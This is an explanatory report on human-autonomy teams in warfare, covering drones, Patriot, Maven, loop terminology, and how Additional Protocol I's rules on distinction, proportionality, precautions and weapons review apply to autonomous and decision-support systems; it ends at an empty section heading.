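# Human-autonomy teaming in war: the strategic, political and legal limits

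## What is a human-autonomy team, and what kinds of rule govern it?

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that can act with some independence, working interdependently on a shared task. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and researchers apply it to hospitals, cockpits and video games as well as war. In armed forces, the machines search for targets, recommend attacks or carry them out. The people who work with them are subject to the law of armed conflict (the treaties and customary rules on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law), their government's policy, and their own service's doctrine and orders.

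### Teammates and tools

Pilots trust their lives to autopilots with little worry. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast the autopilot with a drone that replaces a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The same pilots would probably recoil from flying with the drone. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, but the drone has to respond to a changing fight, so the pilot needs to know what it is about to do and whether it has detected the same threats.

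Lyons and colleagues derive five elements of a human-autonomy team from this contrast. The machine has agency, meaning the capability and authority to act without instruction at each step. It communicates with the person, and it conveys its intent. Person and machine work from compatible models of the task, the division of labour and each other's strengths. Each depends on the other for the result. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in a review also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, used a shorter test to select 76 empirical studies. McNeese lists the criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. Two or more members must work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a role of its own and a significant degree of agency.

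Interdependence is the most important element in both accounts, and it comes in degrees. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes four of these from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, the members contribute separately, as when a drone and a patrol search different valleys. A drone that only adds photographs to a shared collection is hard to distinguish from a camera. In sequential work, one member must finish before another starts. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, everyone interacts at once.

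"Shared goals" should be read modestly. Lyons and colleagues expect a team to take its overall objectives from its parent organisation, leaving the machine to handle only the immediate goals of the task. A drone shares a pilot's goal in that both work toward the same assigned result, whether or not machines can have aims.

Roles in a team can also change during the work. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) uses the term "role fluidity" for this, and one definition that Hughes and Habli quote has the members' roles "dynamically adapting" throughout. Roles in military teams are less fluid. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, give people the overall mission and the high-level decisions, and give machines the assigned tasks. Roles change mostly when a person hands a function to the machine or takes it back. Roles were divided similarly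 in the 54 laboratory experiments that Hughes and Habli classified. People managed others in 20 experiments and machines did so in two, while machines advised in 32 and people did so in four.

The line between teammate and tool is not very firm. Lyons and colleagues themselves place the difference between automation and autonomy "in the eye of the human beholder", and they cite a survey in which about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they used as a teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found no consistent definition in the literature, and Hughes and Habli doubt that existing definitions would let a researcher tell a teammate from a tool.

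Whether a machine counts as a "teammate" matters less for law and policy than it might seem. The term describes how the machine works with people and how they regard it. It does not give the machine legal standing or relieve the humans of any duty. That is a reason to prefer the broad definition, which also covers software that only makes recommendations. Lyons and colleagues would exclude much of that software because they see it as support for an individual's own work.

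### Three military teams

The United States Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters and take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reported the first production orders in June 2026, with more than 150 aircraft planned by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 in the long run. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes a flight that October in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent one drone broad tactical instructions, and the drone's onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

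Three months earlier, the same type of drone had fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The announcement also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot consents to the shot and the aircraft carries out the rest of the sequence. How much the pilot decides then depends on how wide the parameters are, which the Air Force does not specify.

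The American Patriot air defence system, which entered service in 1984, is a much older example of a human-autonomy team. It shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on it in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in Hawley (2017), *Patriot Wars*. The modes give the same crew quite different jobs. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and engaging them is too complex, for a person to take a direct part in each step, so the operator supervises instead.

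In a targeting cell, by contrast, the machine may have no weapon. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to American forces, grew out of a 2017 project to sort through drone footage. It now combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and picks out possible targets. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available aircraft and weapons, and presented a commander with options. More than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir says that the software does not decide to use lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of a Reuters report from March 2026.

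### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. However simple its programming, a weapon is autonomous if no person has to act between the machine's choice of a target and the use of force.

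By that test, Maven is decision support. The Air Force's drones are not autonomous weapons if pilots use them as the Air Force describes, however independently they fly. Patriot is an autonomous weapon system in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, so a system's classification can depend on the mode it is in. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode in which the machine fires under human supervision, to protect bases, ships or vehicles from attacks that leave too little time for closer human control.

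The two kinds of machine can also be used in sequence. A decision-support system may nominate an area or a type of vehicle, and a commander may then send an autonomous weapon to attack whatever matches. In that case, a person has chosen the category of target but not the individual target.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement refer to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can watch the system and stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the system is activated. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment in which each participant monitored four artificial teammates that identified targets, included close parallels to the first two. Under "consent", an agent marked an object as friendly, neutral or enemy, and the participant confirmed or changed the mark.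 Under "veto", the agent's mark took effect unless the participant stepped in. The agent did the same work in both conditions, but the effect of not responding differed, which matters because someone who is busy, tired or confused can be expected not to respond.

No treaty on the law of armed conflict uses these labels, and having a human "in the loop" or "out of the loop" does not by itself make a system lawful or unlawful. Many states and campaigners want a legal standard of "meaningful human control", which concerns what people understand and can limit. Putting a person in the loop guarantees neither understanding nor the ability to set limits. The labels describe only the moment of firing, not who chose the area, the type of target and the length of the mission. An operator who approves every shot may see only a symbol on a screen, while a commander who releases a weapon that cannot be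 recalled may have confined it to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes.

Observers do not apply the labels consistently. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships against incoming missiles. Defense One (2025) describes it as shooting "without requiring human permission or input", and Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament notes that in automatic mode it can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. A sailor watching with a hand near the switch is on the loop, but it is hard to say which label applies if the sailor has gone to the other side of the room. British doctrine called the weapon "automated" rather than "autonomous".

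An accident in the 2003 Iraq war shows how little a crew can learn about its own situation from the label. After Patriot shot down a British Tornado, commanders told units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the automatic mode could fire. According to Hawley, radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle wanted to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The standby procedure had put him back in the loop, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. His order unintentionally gave approval to fire, and the first available launcher destroyed a US Navy F-18.

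### One attack, step by step

American forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher is hidden near a village, and a targeting cell with decision-support software works with an armed drone.

| Step | What a machine can do | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scan satellite, drone and radar data and flag a vehicle that resembles a launcher | Staff choose where to search and what counts as a match; an analyst can reject the flag |
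| Fix | Combine sensors to establish the vehicle's position and propose an identity | An analyst checks the identity against information the software lacks, or asks for another look |
| Track | Follow the truck and predict where it will go | An operator watches for civilians nearby and can redirect the drone |
| Target | Match weapons to the target, estimate the damage and rank the options | A commander, often with a legal adviser, chooses an option, changes it or refuses; he or she also sets limits of time and place |
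| Engage | Manoeuvre, fire and home in; in an autonomous weapon, also select the target | A person in the loop approves, and a person on the loop can stop the attack; some weapons allow an abort in flight |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after and estimate the damage | An analyst judges what the weapon hit and whom it harmed; the commander decides whether to strike again |

Both machines and people can act at all six steps, but people have more time to intervene at some steps than at others. Before the target step, an analyst who has doubts can usually ask for another picture. During the engagement, people may have only seconds. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, but only if they notice in that time that something is wrong.

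Software also shortens the early steps. In the tportal account, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, says that the work in a Maven demonstration used to take hours. Some of that time was drudgery, but a person might also have had second thoughts during it.

With an autonomous weapon system, the last human decision comes earlier. The commander sets the type of target, the area and the duration before activation, and the machine then finds, fixes and engages targets by itself. When the commander decides, nobody knows which particular target the weapon will hit or who will be near it.

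### Law, policy, doctrine and orders

The law of armed conflict binds states and the other parties to a conflict, and individuals can stand trial for war crimes. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. No government can repeal the law of armed conflict alone. Three of its principles come up wherever machines take part in attacks.

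Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm means incidental death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects.

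The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. If it turns out that the target is not a military objective, or that civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

Policy consists of rules that a government imposes on its own forces and can change when it likes. One example is the Air Force's commitment that a human will decide every weapon release from its drones, which a future Air Force secretary could drop without breaking any treaty. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports that a panel linked this practice to Directive 3000.09, the defence department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The commitment is stricter than the directive, which requires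 "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

Doctrine is a force's published guidance on how to fight, and commanders may depart from it when they have good reason. They have no such freedom with orders, which include rules of engagement. These rules set out when and how units may use force, and are often stricter than the law. Doctrine and orders can change quickly while the law on attacks stays the same, as happened with Patriot. When the system first entered service, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Army came to rely on that mode. After the F-18 incident the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Doctrine can also be withdrawn, as the British Ministry of Defence has done with the publication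 that called Phalanx "automated".

When rules conflict, law prevails over policy, and policy over doctrine and orders. A conflict arises when a lower rule requires or permits what a higher one forbids. Most differences arise because the lower rule is stricter, in which case soldiers can and must obey both. A government cannot use its own policy or statutes to excuse a breach of international law, although its domestic courts may have to apply those statutes. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

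The consequences of a breach also differ. If a Patriot crew in 2003 had fired on a correctly identified Iraqi bomber without Air Force approval, it would have disobeyed orders and faced discipline at home, but the attack itself could have been lawful. A crew ordered to shoot down an airliner that it knew carried only civilians would have had to refuse, regardless of the officer's rank or the system's mode.

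## What does the law of armed conflict require people in the team to decide?

Four articles of Additional Protocol I contain most of an attacker's duties. Article 48 states the rule of distinction, Article 51 protects civilians, Article 52 protects civilian objects, and Article 57 lists precautions. Diplomats negotiated these articles between 1974 and 1977. They do not mention weapons that select their own targets, but they are written on the assumption that somebody plans an attack, checks the target and decides to go ahead.

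A machine cannot owe any of these duties. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, says the rules bind combatants and the parties to a conflict, not machines. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that the draft text under negotiation in Geneva in May 2025 made the same point. The dispute is about how much of the work a person can leave to a machine and still meet the duty.

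### The duties one by one

Article 48 places the duty of distinction on the parties to the conflict, so a state that fields a human-autonomy team bears that duty however the team divides its work. Software can help to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but a state that relies on it needs to know how often the software gets this wrong.

Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker therefore has to know what a person is doing at the moment of the strike, and sometimes why. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the participation lasts, but one who wants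 to sell the weapons keeps it, even though a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

Attackers must also spare soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that machines can manage more of this than critics allow. Uniforms make most soldiers recognisable in a war between regular armies, and the law protects surrendering soldiers only if they clearly express their intention, for example by laying down arms and raising both hands. Machines can recognise such gestures. The ICRC is more doubtful. A soldier putting a rifle down and a soldier about to shoulder one may look alike to a sensor. Better sensors might solve that problem, but they would not settle what a white flag means, because states disagree on whether it signals surrender or a wish to talk.

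Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that the user cannot aim at one or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Before releasing a weapon, the user must therefore know how it will behave in that particular place, including what its sensors measure, how it reacts to jamming or decoys, and what matches its target profile (the stored description, such as a radar signature or hull shape, that triggers a strike). The ICRC says that using a system without being able to predict or explain its effects is like firing blind. A machine can help here by making an attack more accurate. The United States gives the example of a missile that an operator fires at an air defence battery and that then homes in on the battery's radar emissions. If testing shows that this function only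 improves the missile's aim, it raises no new legal problem.

Under Article 52, an object must meet the definition of a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The attacker needs to know what the object contributes to the enemy's military action and what destroying it would achieve. A recogniser detects something simpler, such as whether the object looks like a tank. In a war between two armies, that is usually enough to identify a tank as a military objective. Appearance is often not enough for a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned, because the lorry is a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front but probably not the day after. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, a limit that Article 52 does not contain.

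In case of doubt, the Protocol treats a person as a civilian and presumes that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the American manual now describes a comparable duty, which requires forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt begins or ends, which is awkward when a machine reports its confidence as a number.

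Article 57 opens with a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. This covers military operations in general, including movements before combat, so it applies to an autonomous supply lorry as well as to an armed drone. The article does not specify who must take the care, and engineers can meet much of the duty in the design. For example, Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites two other lawyers' view that an autonomous aircraft should be able to lose contact with its operator without crashing into civilian property.

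The more specific duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the negotiations, Switzerland objected that this wording could burden junior officers with their superiors' decisions. According to a 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat where a low-ranking officer has to decide. The phrase therefore covers both a general who approves a plan and a lieutenant who activates a weapon. The United States points out that not everyone in the chain of command has to perform every duty.

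People who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target as far as is feasible, meaning as far as is practicable in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that commanders must use the most effective means reasonably available, obtain more information if they are in doubt, and attack only once they are convinced that the target is military, but that the duty does not require them to be right. If time passes between the plan and the strike, they must update the information. Machines can probably contribute more to verification than to any other duty, because they can search more imagery than a staff could, compare data from different sensors, and take a second look without risking a crew.

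The duty to minimise civilian harm through the choice of weapons and tactics also covers the timing of an attack. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb urban areas of Iraq at night, when people had left the streets. In Quéguiner's view, a state need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use any it has when practicable. The duty can therefore favour an autonomous weapon or rule one out. The United States suggests that a system that can pick out enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. The ICRC points out that an attacker may have to use a different weapon if it would allow a person to intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

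Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software can help compare targets and distribute warnings. However, it is hard to warn the right people if nobody knows which vehicle an autonomous weapon will strike, or when.

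### Must a person evaluate each attack?

The ICRC reads these articles as requiring the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine for themselves that it is lawful, using judgement specific to the context. In the ICRC's view, they cannot delegate that determination to a machine. Jensen reads the articles as regulating results and leaving the means open. On this reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine may one day perform as well as a person or better. Jensen quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney regarded human control as a useful means of applying the law.

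Much of Article 57's wording supports the human-evaluation reading. "Those who plan or decide" are people, and the proportionality rule depends on the civilian harm and military advantage that they can expect. A software estimate becomes their expectation only if they have reason to adopt it. But none of the four articles mentions human judgement, and the delegates who argued over "plan or decide" were arguing about rank. Nobody in the 1970s had much reason to ask whether a machine could decide. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen also quotes, calls the law's human-centred approach a product of its history.

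The results reading fits Articles 48, 51 and 52 better, since they mostly set out what an attacker may and may not target. It fits Article 57 poorly, because that article regulates the care that people take. A commander who shells an unidentified vehicle without checking breaches the duty to verify, even if the vehicle turns out to be a tank. If a commander checks everything and an enemy ruse defeats the checks, civilians may die without any breach. Good results from a machine therefore help a commander only if he or she had grounds to expect them.

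The two sides are closer than this suggests. The ICRC does not read existing law as requiring a person in the loop. It accepts that a user may evaluate all of an autonomous weapon's possible strikes before activation, as long as the weapon is limited strictly enough to make that possible. The United States expects the commander to consider how reliable the weapon is, what risk it poses to civilians and which further precautions are feasible. Both positions require a person to make a decision and to have a sound basis for it. The treaty text supports that requirement, but it does not support a duty to look at each target individually or Jensen's view that regulation should not focus on who or what brings about compliance.

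Government statements do not settle the question. In 2019 the expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, called human judgement "essential" to ensuring that these weapons are used lawfully. That wording is compatible with Ney's position because it treats judgement as a means of ensuring lawful use. Jensen counts Greece and Germany among the states that think the law requires a degree of human control. Britain argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

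Some supporters of human control also doubt that existing law clearly requires it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treat meaningful human control as a potentially new requirement, with some support in the general principles of the law of armed conflict and more in human rights law. They point out that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier can hold fire out of mercy, whereas an autonomous weapon will systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. This is a good argument for keeping people involved even if machines become more accurate. It is weaker as a reading of the Protocol, because an order to attack every lawful target would not in itself breach any of the four articles.

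### What counts as one attack?

Much of the remaining disagreement is over how long a single attack lasts and how much ground it covers. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", without saying where one attack ends and the next begins. If an armed drone patrols 40 square kilometres for three hours and strikes five radars without further human input, the army might have carried out one attack or five. The first attack might have begun at launch or when the drone's sensors found the first radar.

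In the ICRC's view, there are five attacks, and each began when a person activated the drone. Every strike has to satisfy all the rules, but the commander has to assess the strikes before launch, allowing for changes he or she can reasonably foresee over the three hours. One of the ICRC's reasons is that only people can make the legal assessment, and activation is their last chance to make it. This reason assumes that the law requires human evaluation, so it cannot be evidence for that requirement. The comparison with mines is better evidence, because a 1996 protocol applies several of the usual rules on attacks from when soldiers lay a mine rather than when it explodes.

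The United States leaves the matter more open. It argues that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. This makes sense for a system that protects a base against rockets, because a crew might leave it switched on for months without it firing. But the United States still expects the commander to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, and the duty of constant care applies to military operations whether or not an attack has begun. This matters for the patrolling drone, because it would be dangerous if no duty applied until a sensor found a match, when no person would be deciding anything.

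Whether the drone's patrol is lawful can depend on how much of it counts as one attack. If the whole patrol is a single attack, the commander can weigh the benefit of disabling an air defence network against all the civilian harm expected over the three hours. If it is five unrelated attacks, the destruction of each radar has to justify the civilian harm around that radar. The ICRC agrees that strikes on radars can count together if they form part of a concerted attack on the enemy's air defences and that attack is a finite event with defined limits. Quéguiner gives a similar example of an army that has to destroy all the bridges over a river to stop an advance. Destroying one bridge achieves little, so a pilot who considers only that bridge may think the harm excessive.

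Article 51 prohibits an attacker from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town or village as if they were one. A commander therefore cannot treat a whole town containing three artillery pieces as a single target. An area of land can be a military objective, however, such as a mountain pass that enemy tanks will have to use.

### Proportionality

Proportionality is a value judgement, even when all the information behind it is technical. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the Protocol does not define how many deaths or destroyed houses are "excessive" for a given gain. Two commanders could therefore agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether to carry it out.

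Software can estimate much of that information. It can predict how far fragments will travel, how many people are usually in a building at a given hour, and how the damage would change with a smaller bomb or a different fuse. It is likely to be less reliable at predicting indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power because a strike cut a cable. Those effects also count if they are reasonably foreseeable. Military advantage is even harder to estimate because it depends on plans and intentions that may not be in any database. Destroying a bridge may give a large advantage on the morning when the enemy needs to cross it and almost none the following day.

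A programmer could write a limit into the software, such as no more than two expected civilian deaths for each rocket launcher. The software would apply a value judgement that a person had made in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, doubts that a system can learn such judgements, because it would need precise labels for terms that the law may have left vague on purpose. Jensen does not consider this an insurmountable legal obstacle. The difficulty hardly arises in some settings, for example when a gun fires only at incoming missiles over empty sea, with rounds that destroy themselves in flight. The expected civilian harm is then so low that any reasonable weighing of it against the military advantage gives the same answer. In a city, the answer may depend entirely on how much weight the commander gives to each.

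Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time, not by what investigators discovered afterwards. The principle goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 in the mistaken belief that Soviet forces would follow them. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because of the information he had when he gave the order. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, the standard varies with access to information. For example, an infantryman in a trench can often see that an enemy is helpless when a pilot overhead cannot.

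The United States says that whether a person can reasonably rely on an automated assessment that a target is military depends on how consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator gives its output appropriate weight against other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. The same considerations apply fairly well to an estimate of civilian harm. A commander should know what the estimate leaves out and how old its data are. If the software predicts two people in a house but a drone crew has just watched thirty arrive for a wedding, a reasonable commander disregards the prediction. A warning from the software is also part of the information available, so a commander who ignores it for no good reason cannot later claim not to have known.

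### When the radio link fails

Article 57 does not specify who must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Quéguiner interprets the duty to cancel or suspend as binding everyone involved, including those who carry out the attack, because they may learn something the planners did not know. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had struck a convoy in Yugoslavia several times, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled the operation after reports of civilian vehicles. The same month, NATO described a pilot who noticed a church near a radar site after releasing a guided weapon and steered the weapon into some woods.

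Both cases required a way to stop the weapon and someone who could see the target. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to hunt for mobile artillery along a road, and enemy jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. A patrol then reports that families on tractors have started using the road. It is now apparent that the attack may be unlawful, so the commander must do whatever is still practicable, such as trying another frequency, sending a relay aircraft or warning the families. If none of these measures works, the commander has probably not breached the duty to cancel, just as a gunner does not breach it by failing to recall a shell already fired.

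The commander may still have breached a duty at launch. Jamming is common in war, so the commander should normally have foreseen losing the link and decided whether the drone would then hold its fire, fly home, destroy itself or continue to attack. A commander who chooses "continue" gives up the chance to cancel the attack and has to be able to justify every strike that might follow. That may be possible for a missile 20 seconds from a warship on the open sea, but it would be much harder for a drone with two hours of fuel above a public road.

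The ICRC argues that users must be able to monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time, and that weapons without this capability must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves, with self-deactivation as a backup. The Protocol contains no such design rule, but the United States, by analogy with mines, also recommends considering monitoring and self-deactivation as precautions. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. This follows from the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and it prevents a commander from avoiding the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop.

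A drone could also break off an attack by itself, for example if its camera detects a red cross or a crowd. Because this part of Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack, it is the best textual support for the results reading, and a commander could reasonably treat such a function as one precaution among others. But the function responds only to the warning signs its designers anticipated, so misclassifying a tractor as a howitzer would not by itself trigger it.

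### Choosing the area and the duration

If a recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, then in an area with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles it will flag, on average, 19 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones, so about 70% of its detections will be correct. In an area with 5 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same recogniser will flag about 5 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, and only about 19% of its detections will be correct.

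With M military and C civilian vehicles in the area, the share of detections that are correct is:

0.95M ÷ (0.95M + 0.02C)

The share of detections that are correct depends on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles. It is 95% with 2.5 civilian vehicles for each military one, and falls to 50% with 47.5.

| Setting | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Share correct |
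|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area largely closed to civilians | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Mixed area | 20 | 400 | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Same mixed area over six hours, with 100 more civilian vehicles arriving each hour | 20 | 1,000 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Mainly civilian area | 5 | 1,000 | 4.75 | 20 | 19% |

The commander who sets the area and duration therefore also determines, perhaps unknowingly, how often the machine will be right. Tests before fielding can measure the 95% and the 2%, but not the traffic on a given road on a given afternoon. The table also assumes that the recogniser assesses each vehicle once. If it assessed each of 400 civilian vehicles ten times, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 73 at least once. The errors would probably not be independent, because a crane that resembles a rocket launcher in one assessment is likely to resemble one in the next. The true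 figure would then be between 8 and 73, and a commander would need test results to know where in that range it fell.

Even when the recogniser correctly detects a military vehicle, the vehicle may not be a lawful target. It could be an ambulance, or its crew could be trying to surrender.

With decision-support software, a person can check all 27 detections in the mixed area. An analyst who rejected six of the eight wrong ones and kept all the correct ones would raise the correct share to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. That depends on the analyst checking the detections rather than simply accepting the machine's output. If there is no urgency, a 30% chance that a flagged vehicle is civilian is a clear reason to look again before attacking, under both the duty to verify and the United States' criteria for relying on an automated assessment.

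An autonomous weapon with enough ammunition would attack all 27, including about eight civilian vehicles. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate in almost this situation, where a user activates a weapon against military vehicles such as troop carriers and can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes instead that using an anti-tank weapon in an area with civilian construction vehicles may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

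These conclusions differ partly because each side counts attacks differently. If the whole operation is a single attack, the eight civilian vehicles look like incidental harm, which the commander can weigh against the 19 military ones. If each strike is an attack, eight of them hit civilian vehicles and bring no military advantage. The ICRC's conclusion is more convincing in the mixed area. Incidental harm usually means harm to civilians near a military target, but here the weapon would select the civilian vehicles themselves, and the commander would know before launch to expect about eight such strikes.

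Supporters of the results reading could answer that people make mistakes too. If soldiers with binoculars misidentified 5% of the civilian vehicles, they would attack 20, while the machine would attack eight. The lower number is a good reason to prefer the machine if the attack is lawful, but it does not make the attack lawful.

Before activating the weapon, the commander could limit it to ten strikes. This would reduce the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from eight to about three, but each strike would still have a 30% chance of hitting one. To lower that chance, the commander would have to choose an area with less civilian traffic, shorten the mission, wait for an hour when the road is nearly empty, or narrow the target profile to a type of vehicle that civilians do not drive.

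## How is a system checked before it may be used?

A commander who sends a drone to hunt vehicles along a road has to know how often it will mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. This can't be measured just before the attack, so the commander relies on engineers who tested the drone beforehand, and also on lawyers who concluded that the weapon was lawful to use at all. A treaty requires most states to carry out the legal review, while testing and any approval by senior officials are mainly matters of national policy.

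### The legal review of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty starts at the study stage, when a design is still easy to change, and it covers the weapons a state buys as well as those it makes.

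The article leaves almost everything else to the state, including who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether to publish the result. The states known to conduct reviews include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, but most parties to the Protocol have never described a procedure. Sweden and the United States began reviews in 1974, three years before diplomats adopted the Protocol. The United States is still not a party and conducts its reviews under its defence department's rules.

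Reviewers usually start with treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate by nature, or would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They judge the weapon by its normal expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

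Autonomy has little effect on whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, because a warhead wounds people in the same way whoever or whatever chose the target. But autonomy makes it much harder to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate. To review an artillery shell, a lawyer needs to know roughly how accurate it is and how far its fragments fly. For a vehicle-hunting drone, the lawyer also needs to know its error rates for different vehicles, in different weather and against decoys, and what it does when it loses its signal.

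Few weapons fail the test everywhere. The drone might be lawful in a desert that the army has closed to civilians but unlawful in a market town. Reviewers can therefore approve it on conditions, such as a maximum flight time or a ban on use in towns. The conditions help only if the commander learns of them through orders and training, or if they are built into the software as limits. Even then, the commander has to assess each attack.

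### Why software is hard to review

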